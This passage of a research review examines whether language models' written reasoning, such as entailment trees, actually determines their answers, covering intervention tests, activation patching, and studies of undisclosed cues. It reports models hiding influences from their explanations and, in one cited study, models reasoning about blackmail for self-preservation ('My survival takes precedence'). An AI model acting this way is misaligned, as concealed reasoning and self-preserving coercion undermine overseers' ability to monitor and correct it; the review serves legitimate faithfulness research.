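| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

These figures are averages over 1,200 questions from four datasets, including HotpotQA and OpenBookQA, for one model related to Claude 1.3. Prompting with examples that contained no reasoning gave 79.7% accuracy, so factored decomposition kept about a third of chain of thought's gain over this baseline.

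The first two tests give different results for chain-of-thought decomposition, which is three times as sensitive to mistakes as chain of thought but hardly more sensitive to truncation. This may be because the model can recover from a missing subanswer more easily than from a wrong one. If a subanswer gives the wrong year for The Shins' formation, such as 2010, the comparison with Paramore is reversed, but the model can fill in a missing date from memory.

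The last row of the table concerns a user's suggestion that influenced the answer but never appeared in the reasoning. Factored decomposition reduced this influence, as expected when the model answers subquestions without seeing the suggestion. But the model still saw the suggestion at the final stage, where it could disregard the subanswers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that the subanswers sometimes supported more than one option, and in those cases the subanswers alone can't have determined the choice.

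### Structures with a computable answer

Measuring how often a model follows an edited tree requires knowing what answer the edited tree implies. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks in which the model writes a structure before its answer, and a program can compute the implied answer from that structure. A grading rubric implies a score, answers to yes-or-no subquestions imply a verdict on a claim, a database query implies whether a statement about a table is true, and a step-by-step record of a program's variables implies the program's output.

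The study tested twelve models with up to 235 billion parameters and turned off built-in reasoning in those that had it. The researchers first checked whether each model's answer matched the structure it had generated. Then they edited the structure, gave it back to the model with the same question, and checked whether the new answer matched the edit. Averaged over the models, the share of cases that passed both checks was 18 to 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the first on three of the tasks. On the table task it was 7 points lower, but few cases there had passed even the first check.

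The problem is clearest in the largest model, Qwen3-235B. When it predicted a program's output, its answer matched its own record of the variables 74% of the time. When the record was edited, its answer matched the edited record only 17% of the time. The program and its input were still in the prompt, so the model could work out the output without the record.

Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. A teacher who fixes a mistake in a model's rubric therefore can't assume the model will update the score.

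A model could also fail by adding up the rubric incorrectly, so not every failure meant that it had ignored the structure. Somov and colleagues therefore had eight models pass the structure to an external program that computed the answer. The gap between the two checks fell below 3 points in most cases. With this setup, the answer depends on the displayed steps by design, as in the systems that look up or calculate an answer from a proof, and the model only has to copy the structure correctly. Telling a model to trust the structure over the original input worked much less reliably. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest version of this instruction raised the share that passed both checks from 52% to 63% on grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking.

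In *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026) used a format closer to a proof, in which models label each step with the earlier steps it depends on. They sampled 20 chains per question, turned each into a graph, picked the one most similar to the rest, and told the model not to reuse any steps or conclusions from that chain. The more capable models kept their accuracy by finding other routes to the answer. A model that can support its answer in several ways may not depend on any one of them.

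### Editing the text and editing the activations

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares a text edit with an edit to the model's internal state on the same questions. Each question requires a chain of two to six lookups in a list of facts about invented names. The model writes the result of each lookup as a numbered step, so the chain resembles an entailment tree in which every step combines the previous conclusion with one new fact. The researchers replaced the name in one step with another that would lead to a specific different answer if the model continued from it.

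Qwen3-4B gave the answer supported by the altered step in 88.2% of 873 text edits, even though the original fact was still in the prompt.

For the internal version, they used activation patching, leaving the text of the step unchanged but replacing the activations at its tokens with activations from a run in which the model had written the other name. At the layer used for their main results, this changed the answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they patched the same activations into a random position. Patching the fact in the prompt and letting the model write all its steps again changed 83% of answers, which suggests that patching a step had most of the effect this method could achieve.

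Editing the text and patching one layer usually gave the same result, but 111 items changed only under the text edit and 14 only under patching. The gap between the two methods was 20.2 points on two-step questions and 6.6 points on six-step questions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model's own steps matter. Patching may instead understate the effect, because changing one layer leaves traces of the original name elsewhere in the network. Under either explanation, most steps had a real influence.

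The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps. Patching changed 68.4% of its answers on two-step questions and 29.7% on six-step questions. Both models' scores are based only on runs that gave a correct answer in the exact format requested, and fewer than half of the smaller model's runs did. Pan and Pan's analysis shows that excluding the other runs can raise a score.

### Which sentences matter most

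Reasoning models write much longer text, in which most sentences may make little difference. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues used two methods to measure the importance of each sentence in 20 responses to difficult mathematics questions. The responses came from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and averaged 144 sentences.

The simpler way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model before and after it and force an answer each time. By this measure, sentences that carried out calculations mattered most. But a calculation may follow inevitably from an earlier choice of approach. Once a model starts working forwards from "Charlie is blue", for instance, it will almost certainly derive that he is kind.

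The other way is to remove a sentence S and let the model continue 100 times from that point. The researchers keep the continuations in which the replacement sentence T differs in meaning from S, and compare their final answers with those from continuations that include S:

importance(S) = D[p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical and grows the more they differ. By this measure, the most important sentences set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. A test that corrupts one calculation at a time could therefore miss the sentence that led to all the calculations. In an entailment tree, the choice of which facts to combine is the closest thing to a plan, but the tree shows only the result of that choice.

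The researchers also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. These effects correlated with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 responses, but weakly (0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences close together).

### Removing a reason that the model can write again

A reasoning model may restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, kept resampling until the idea was absent from the rest of the text. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and they measure the sentence's importance only in responses where the idea never returns.

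Macar and colleagues applied this method to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to protect itself. The models' reasoning included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and their absence had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences about planning the blackmail had more effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were closer to post-hoc rationalizations than to causes. Intervention tests can thus identify stated reasons that have little effect on a decision, even when other parts of the reasoning do affect it.

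They also compared ways of inserting a new thought, such as doubt or an ethical objection. Sentences written by hand or taken from another response usually changed the rate of blackmail very little, but sentences with the same meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A model may overlook or overwrite a sentence that does not fit what it was writing, so the small effect of a handwritten edit is not good evidence that the reasoning has no influence.

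They also ran a form of mediation analysis. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they took a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of its reasoning, the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times from each point.

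The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the reasoning was copied. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint therefore influenced the answer at least partly through the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint.

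## What a changed or unchanged answer shows

Suppose a tester changes "Charlie is young" to "Charlie is not young" in the tree, and the model still answers that Charlie is quiet. It is tempting to conclude that the tree was a rationalization. Lanham and colleagues reasoned in a similar way about answers that stay the same with and without written reasoning, as Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) explain in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. The inference needs five premises:

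1. The answer depended on the step that the tester edited.
2. The model accepted the edit and did not correct it.
3. The model could not get the answer from anywhere except the tree.
4. The model uses a tree that it finds in its context in the same way as a tree that it is writing.
5. If the tree did not influence the answer, the model wrote it to justify the answer.

The last premise, like the others, can be false. The tree and the answer may have come separately from the same hidden computation, or the tree may accurately report internal steps after the fact, as an explanation mentioning Texas would have done in Anthropic's Dallas example.

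### Steps the answer did not need

If the theory also states that Charlie is young, "Charlie is quiet" has two proofs, one using the stated fact and one deriving his age from his being kind. Philosophers call such a conclusion overdetermined. The model may have relied on the derivation, but if the tester cuts it from the tree, the stated fact still supports "True". Deleting only the stated fact would not change the answer either, because the tree still derives his age. Each edit alone suggests that the deleted item had no influence, although the answer needs at least one of the two.

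Other steps are unnecessary. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaces single steps in reasoning models' text with incompatible ones and has the model rewrite the rest. Each step gets a score, and a score near 1 means the original success depended on that step. Over ten questions, the average was 0.41, and it rose to 0.88 after the researchers pruned the text. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) likewise reports that a small share of steps influences the answer and that these are interspersed with steps that make little difference. It cautions that its method may miss some causal pathways. A tester who edits one step at random will therefore often see no change, even if the answer depends on other steps.

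### Errors that the model corrects

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often a model recovers from an error inserted into its reasoning. They took correct responses by Gemma 2 9B, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Another model sorted the 21,238 continuations into those that followed the error to a wrong answer, those that explicitly corrected it, and those that reached the right answer without mentioning it, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass.

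| Questions | Silent bypass | Explicit correction | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

If a model recovers the right answer after a step in its tree is altered, the unaltered steps may have made the recovery possible. For example, a model that checks the altered step "Charlie is not young" against "Charlie is kind" and restores the original conclusion has used one part of the tree to correct another. Jia and Mu therefore go too far in holding that, if the model recovers the right answer, the written reasoning did not determine it.

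Corrections are also hard to distinguish from bypasses. The sorting model classified between 4% and 89% of the recoveries as silent bypass, depending on how Jia and Mu worded its instructions. Two human annotators, who agreed on 97% of a sample of 500, judged many of the supposed corrections to be bypasses. The share of responses that followed the error hardly depended on who did the sorting.

Models often repair errors even when told not to. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, wanted models that could imitate students' mistakes for use in testing tutoring systems. They gave each model a word problem and a student's flawed working with the final answer hidden, and told it to continue without correcting anything. Their measure, forward consistency, is how often the model arrives at the student's wrong answer. They also count separately the cases where it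 arrives at the correct one:

| Model | Followed the flawed working | Repaired it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6% | 70.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning effort) | 50.6% | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned to follow | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

An ordinary intervention test can't distinguish a model that repairs a mistake in the tree from one that ignores the tree, since the answer stays the same in both cases. Opus 4.6 would appear to ignore most trees, though it may have read them closely enough to find the mistake. A model can also change its answer more often than it follows the tree. As the last column shows, gpt-oss-20b departed from the right answer in 80% of cases but followed the flawed working in only 51%.

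### Answers available without the tree

The Charlie theory stays in the prompt during the test, so the model can derive the answer again from the facts. Jia and Mu argue that their method avoids this problem because the model continues its own text and is not asked again for an answer. But the question is still in its context, and they attribute the high bypass rate on GSM8K to arithmetic shortcuts that reach the answer without the altered step. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make the same objection to Lanham and colleagues' tests. If reasoning barely improves accuracy, corrupting it cannot show whether the model relies on the reasoning or on the question.

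High accuracy alone can make answers look independent of the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues' model got 4% of ARC Easy questions wrong with reasoning and 4% wrong without it, so the two sets of answers had to match on at least 92% of the questions, regardless of how the model used its reasoning.

Bentham and colleagues examined this problem in three families of open models. They found that weak models often gave the same answer twice because they favoured a particular letter. To correct for this, they used:

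corrected score = P(same answer with and without reasoning) / P(same letter after shuffling the options)

The corrected score correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction). The correction may cause part of this correlation, because a model that knows the answer picks a different letter when the options change order. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful, and caution against measuring faithfulness by the rate of changed answers. They suggest that a capable model's weights may contain the same information as its written reasoning.

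### Erasing a step from the model's weights

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tested this possibility by editing the model instead of its text. Deleting "metals conduct electricity" from an explanation does not delete it from the model's memory, so they try to do the latter:

1. The model writes its reasoning for a multiple-choice question, and the researchers split it into sentences.
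2. For each sentence, they train a copy of the model to make the sentence's content words less likely. They change only one set of weight matrices, which earlier research had linked to stored facts.
3. They ask the copy for an answer without letting it write any reasoning.
4. If erasing any one sentence changes the answer, they count the reasoning as faithful.

A changed answer would mean little if the training had damaged the model. Tutek and colleagues therefore checked that the erased sentence had become less likely (by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and dataset) and that the copy still gave the same answers to other questions (at least 94.8% of the time on average), and they found that accuracy on MMLU hardly changed.

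When LLaMA 3 8B answered ARC Challenge science questions, erasing a sentence changed the answer in 39.6% of cases, while inserting a mistake into the text changed it in 16.2%. Erasure had the larger effect in 12 of 16 model-dataset pairs. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the erasure may have missed the real reasoning or the model may have had another valid route to the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness.

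The experiment covered only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning. Under Lanham and colleagues' comparison, the reasoning in these cases would count as post hoc, yet its content often mattered to the answer. But the copy answered without writing anything, so the written text cannot have produced those answers. The result suggests that the text described knowledge the model drew on internally, and the model could still have written it after choosing its answer.

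Some of the effect may be trivial. In one example, erasing a sentence that directly stated the predicted answer lowered that answer's probability. The checks on other questions also do not rule out that erasing a sentence damages everything the model knows about the topic. The method suits science trees much better than the Charlie tree, because a model can supply science facts from memory, while the facts about Charlie exist only in the prompt.

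### Changed answers that mislead

A changed answer is weak evidence if the model just copied the last conclusion it read. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested for copying with GSM8K solutions that end in "The answer is" and a number. Corrupting the last third of each solution reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed just the answer line, the same corruption reduced accuracy by only 4 points.

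Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line independently. The table shows how often the model gave the correct answer:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered far more than the reasoning above it. Larger models copied it less often. In a similar test, Qwen 2.5 7B followed a wrong answer line every time, Phi-4 (14B) 30% of the time and Qwen 2.5 32B 1% of the time. Removing a tree's root may not prevent copying, because an intermediate conclusion can repeat the hypothesis, as in EntailmentWriter's tree about compression waves.

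The inserted text may also be unlike anything the model would write, as Jia and Mu concede about edits such as "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus". They found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted words than silent bypasses did, which suggests that the models had taken up the content. But when annotators reread BIG-Bench Hard responses that a keyword rule had labelled as following the error, they judged that 40% had ignored it, so some of the wrong answers probably had other causes. In Garcia's experiments, even replacing the answer line with the harmless-looking sentence "Let me verify this computation" led Qwen 2.5 7B to give the wrong sign in 94 of 100 answers.

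Finally, a model may follow a tree it is given without having used the tree it wrote. The fine-tuned Llama model followed students' flawed working most often because Ikram and colleagues had trained it to, so its score doesn't measure how it solves problems unaided. Garcia found a similar difference between writing solutions and reading them. When writing solutions, the models settled on the final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases, which suggests that they needed the intermediate steps. When reading a finished solution, they often copied its last line even though the steps above it were correct.

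### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these text-based tests all measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another and do not examine the computation behind them. A model could be self-consistent even if it produced its answers and explanations through pathways that share no parameters.

To compare the tests, the researchers ran eight of them on 11 models and five tasks. The share of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful on e-SNLI ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. On the same questions, GPT-2 scored 0% when the researchers truncated its reasoning, inserted mistakes or replaced the text with filler, and 100% when they paraphrased it. GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer, which counts as unfaithful in the first three tests but as faithful in the paraphrasing test.

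Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. However, a model can be faithful without passing a test that corrupts steps. For example, a model that used the derivation of Charlie's age would fail such a test if the theory also stated his age.

They propose an alternative that needs no edits. It estimates how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then scores how similar the two patterns are. The score would be low if, for instance, the answer depended mostly on "Charlie is big" and the tree mostly on "Charlie is blue". They acknowledge that this still measures self-consistency, although it gets closer to the model's internal workings.

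Jia and Mu respond to this kind of criticism by narrowing their claim. They ask whether the written steps constrain the answer, and leave open whether the steps reflect the internal computation. This defence is reasonable when the question is whether a tree produces an answer, since a tester then needs to find an effect of the text on the output. But it is still hard to infer from an edited run what happened in the original one. That inference would become harder if developers trained models on self-consistency measures, as *Position* (2026) suggests, because a model might then follow an edited tree only as a result of that training.

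### Controls

Garcia would not interpret any edit until a no-tree baseline shows that the model needs the reasoning:

accuracy with reasoning − accuracy from the question alone > a minimum gap

This excludes questions that the model can answer anyway, but it also limits the conclusions to harder questions. Cox and colleagues used a baseline of this kind and two edits: replacing the reasoning with "..." and changing it to imply the opposite answer. A model that keeps its answer after the first edit but changes it after the second can reach its answer without the reasoning but is still influenced by it.

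Removing the source facts prevents the model from deriving the answer again. After the model has written the Charlie tree, the tester would delete the theory and leave only the edited tree and the statement to judge. A model that then follows the edit can use the tree, but it had little else to use. A model gives stronger evidence of using the tree if it follows the edit while the original facts are still available, as Qwen3-4B usually did in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup chains. Running both versions would show how much of the model's failure to follow the edit comes from rereading the facts.

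To make an edit natural, the tester can resample the tree, as Macar and colleagues did with free-form reasoning, and use a step the model wrote. This takes many samples when the model rarely makes mistakes, because few of its trees will contain "Charlie is not young".

Editing several nodes at once helps with both repair and overdetermination. In Garcia's experiment without answer lines, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 96% with intact reasoning, between 90% and 94% when any one third of it was corrupt, and 6% with no reasoning. The model evidently needed the text but could compensate for errors in any single part. On the Charlie question, the tester would negate "Charlie is kind" and "Charlie is young" together and remove any stated fact about his age. If only the joint edit changes the answer, the steps were relevant but redundant or repairable.

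### Evidence for each causal picture

Strong evidence that the tree produces the answer would come from questions the model cannot answer without a tree. With the root hidden and the theory still in the prompt, a natural edit to an intermediate conclusion would change the answer to the one the edited conclusion implies, but a paraphrase would not change it. Patching the activations at that step without changing its text would have the same effect as the edit, so it would be unlikely that the model was just following the supplied text. In the steering experiment proposed earlier, where the push towards "False" stops before the first leaf, the model would return to "True".

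If the model built the tree for an answer it had already chosen, the answer would stay the same if all the nodes were edited together or if there were no tree. Those results show only that the tree doesn't influence the answer. To show that the answer influences the tree, the same steering experiment would also have to produce a false leaf or an unjustified step in support of "False". Ikram and colleagues recorded an unjustified step of this kind when they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for working that led to a student's wrong answer of 4. The model solved the equation correctly, got 10, and then subtracted 6 without justification.

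If the answer and the tree come from a shared computation by separate routes, changing either one directly should leave the other unchanged, so a correct proof of "Charlie is quiet" might appear next to the answer "False". Damage to something that both routes use would affect both. Tutek and colleagues found part of this pattern. When erasing a sentence had changed the answer, the model's new reasoning supported a different answer from the old reasoning in 67% to 94% of cases. But a model that chose a new answer and then rationalized it would do the same. To distinguish the two accounts, a tester would have to change the answer without erasing any facts and see whether the tree also changes.

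## Whether trees leave out what moved the answer

Intervention tests change the written steps while keeping the question fixed, but a tester can also add a cue to the question and let the model write its own explanation. The cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", should make no difference to the answer. If the answer moves to B, the tester checks whether the explanation mentions the professor.

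Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, describe the procedure:

1. The model answers each question with and without the cue. The tester keeps only the cases where the answer switched to the one the cue suggests.
2. Another model judges whether the response attributes the switch to the cue. Repeating the cue's text is not enough.

The result is a disclosure rate:

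disclosure rate = P(response attributes the answer to the cue | answer switched to the cued option)

One of their questions asks which culture people used to call the temple-mound builders. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview normally gives the right answer, Mississippian, but switches to Hohokam when a professor favours it. In one response, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed to fit best but went with the professor's answer. In another, it just asserted that the Hohokam had links to the temple-mound builders.

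An explanation can pass every test that corrupts its steps and still leave out what moved the answer, as can happen when a system picks evidence to suit an answer it already favours. Those tests show whether the answer depends on the tree, but a cue, such as a professor's opinion, can change which tree the model writes. The answer then depends on the tree, which in turn depends on a cue it doesn't mention.

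Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased models' answers to BIG-Bench Hard questions, for instance by having the user suggest an answer or by putting the right option in the same position in every example in the prompt. Accuracy fell, and the explanations supported the biased answers without mentioning the bias. Chua and Evans describe these explanations as post hoc.

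### Inserting a word that matters

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, ran a similar test with words that can be relevant to the answer. They trained a model to insert words that change another model's prediction, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit, the hypothesis mentions "a tall person in a suit", and the model predicted "neutral". With "blue" inserted before "suit", the model correctly predicted "contradiction", but explained that a man is not a tall person.

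Using these insertions and random ones, the researchers found an insertion that changed the answer but went unmentioned in the explanation for up to 37% of inputs from e-SNLI and 59% from CoS-E, a set of explanations for commonsense questions. Each method tried up to 16 insertions per input, and more attempts would probably have found more failures, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary inputs. Models that wrote their explanations without seeing an answer did no better than models that had seen one, and usually did slightly worse.

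An inserted word may also shift the model's attention to another part of the input, so an explanation that ignores the word could still be accurate. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is rare. Random insertions can also make the text incoherent, so *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses GPT to write the insertions.

Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether the stated reasons were sufficient for the answer. One model had to choose which of two sentences violates common sense: "Giraffes have long necks" or "Monkeys have long necks". It chose the monkey sentence and explained that monkeys have short necks. When the researchers replaced the giraffe sentence with this explanation, the model chose the explanation as the one that violates common sense. Up to 40% of explanations on this dataset failed this way, so something other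 than the stated reason must have contributed to the original answer.

### Disclosure by reasoning models

Reasoning models disclose cues more often than earlier models, but the rate varies widely with the cue. Chua and Evans compared three of them with seven other models that also wrote out their reasoning:

| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
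| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square next to the suggested option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

Chua and Evans suggest that models may treat some influences, such as an expert's opinion, as more acceptable to mention. Telling the other models to include all relevant factors did not significantly improve their disclosure.

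*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites that study's overall disclosure rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young used the same types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall disclosure rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 84.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B.

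DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment, so these rates don't show that disclosure has improved since the earlier study.

The measured disclosure rate also depends heavily on the scoring method. For hints that cite a professor, the judge found disclosure in 53.9% of cases, while a method that accepts any of several phrases about an expert's opinion found it in 97.3%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge often found that the reasoning did not depend on the professor's opinion.

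Models may also sometimes leave out a hint because it didn't affect their answer. The hint with the lowest disclosure rate, 35.5%, was a statement that the model had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation. Models switched to the hinted answer in only about 11% of runs with this hint. Chua and Evans found that models change 1% to 5% of their answers even without a cue, so some of these switches probably had nothing to do with the hint.

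### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

Chua and Evans acknowledge that their cues are artificial and may not represent ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of opposite questions without planting cues, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Giving the same answer to both is a contradiction.

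They wrote 4,834 pairs and sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that group of questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least five points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

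GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku with 7.42%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04%, or two pairs, with a short thinking budget. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.37%. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, which makes the lowest rates hard to interpret.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, on the grounds that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, while Argentina is in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs, this time on the grounds that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

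If the argument about hemispheres were written as an entailment tree, it would be valid and its leaves would be true. A reader who saw only that tree would have no reason to suspect that the model was leaning towards "no". The reader could detect this only by comparing the two answers.

Arcuschin and colleagues call this implicit post-hoc rationalization, but they have not proved that the model leaned toward an answer before it began reasoning. Changing the wording of a question may change which facts the model recalls, and those facts may determine the answer. For the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs used inconsistent facts but the same argument, so recall could explain them. Another 18% used the same facts but a different argument, as in the river example, which recall can't explain. Probing also showed that the model's activations partly encoded the lean before the reasoning began.

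### What a tree cannot record

A model can write in free text that it is deferring to a professor. Each step in a valid entailment tree can contain only premises that together entail the next node, so the tree can include such a statement only if it supports a conclusion. The tree therefore leaves out any cause of the answer that isn't evidence for it.

Suppose a model must choose between wood and steel to answer "Which material suits the handle of a camping pan?" The supplied facts support both answers. Wood conducts heat poorly, handles that conduct heat poorly stay cool, and cool handles suit camping pans. Steel does not burn, handles that do not burn can be used over a campfire, and handles that can be used over a campfire suit camping pans.

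The user adds, "My instructor prefers steel", and the model answers "steel" with this tree:

| Step | Children | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steel does not burn; a handle that does not burn can be used over a campfire | A steel handle can be used over a campfire |
| 2 | A steel handle can be used over a campfire; a handle that can be used over a campfire suits a camping pan | Steel suits the handle of a camping pan |

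Both steps are valid and all the leaves come from the supplied facts. Now suppose that a tester gets the following invented results, hiding the root whenever the tester supplies the tree:

| Prompt | Tree | Model answers "steel" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | Model writes its own | 20% |
| Instructor prefers steel | Model writes its own | 85% |
| Instructor prefers steel | Steel tree with step 1's conclusion negated | 15% |
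| Instructor prefers steel | Steel tree with step 1's conclusion reworded | 84% |
| No suggestion | Original steel tree | 75% |

The tree passes the corruption test, because negating a conclusion changes the answer and rewording it does not. But the instructor's preference raised the share of "steel" answers from 20% to 85%, and the tree contains no sign of that preference.

Adding "The instructor prefers steel" as a leaf would not help, because that statement doesn't entail that steel is suitable. The model could add the premise that whatever the instructor prefers is suitable, which a reader could then dispute. The tree would be accurate if the model had treated the instructor's opinion as evidence. But if the suggestion had only made the model more likely to select the facts about steel, the added premise would describe reasoning that never took place.

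A low disclosure rate is hard to interpret because a model that would have mentioned the instructor in free text can't do so in the tree. A tester would need to provide a separate field for influences that are not premises.

A suggestion can do less harm on RuleTaker questions because a false statement has no valid tree. But a user's suggestion that Charlie is quiet might lead a model to a proof it would otherwise have missed. The tree would then be valid and the answer right, even though the model gave that answer because of the suggestion.

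Reasoning models may mention an influence in their reasoning but omit it from the final output, where a user would normally find the tree. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words related to the hints in 10,506 responses that gave the hinted answer. The words appeared in both the reasoning and the final text in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the final text in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93.0% of the reasoning traces and in none of the final texts.

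The search was crude because its keywords included "consistent" and "source", which long reasoning may contain for other reasons. The prompt also asked the model to select an answer, not to explain what influenced it. Still, the results suggest that a tree in the final output may omit an influence that appears in the preceding reasoning.

Ordinary documents can contain similar influences. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that the way a source described its methods affected how much three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B relied on it, with or without written reasoning. Statistically impossible figures had about the same effect as valid ones. This comparison did not measure whether the models disclosed the influence. A tree could omit it by presenting a claim from such a source as a leaf, without indicating that the model chose the claim because the source sounded methodical.

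### When the cue works through the tree

A tree can omit a cue without being a post-hoc rationalization. In the last row of the invented results, the tester gives the model the steel tree without the instructor's suggestion, and the model still answers "steel" 75% of the time. Most of the suggestion's effect could therefore have passed through the tree, with the suggestion changing which argument the model found and that argument changing the answer. The tree would then be an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer, but it would have helped produce that answer.

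In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava looked for this effect in free-form reasoning. They took reasoning that was influenced by a hint but did not mention it, and placed it after the original question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this raised the probability of the hinted answer in all their main tests, on three models of up to 8 billion parameters. Macar and colleagues found a similar effect when they copied reasoning from a hinted prompt into one without the hint.

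Some of the effect may have come from copying, because models sometimes state their answer within the reasoning. The effect also depended on the hint. When metadata in the prompt gave the answer away, the hint mostly acted directly on the answer, as would be expected if the reasoning were a rationalization. More of the effect passed through the reasoning when black squares marked the answer. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning written after the metadata hint even lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

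Zaman and Srivastava also ran other tests on reasoning that had failed to disclose a hint. When they replaced it with "...", the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in up to 60% for Llama 3.2 3B. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

### Omission and fabrication

Researchers disagree about what it means when an explanation omits a cue that influenced the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes Turpin and colleagues' results to suggest that models often make false claims about their reasons. Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation has to compress a distributed computation into a short text, so a missing cue may only show that the explanation is incomplete.

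To test this, they sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. With n responses that gave the hinted answer, of which m mentioned the hint, the estimate is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

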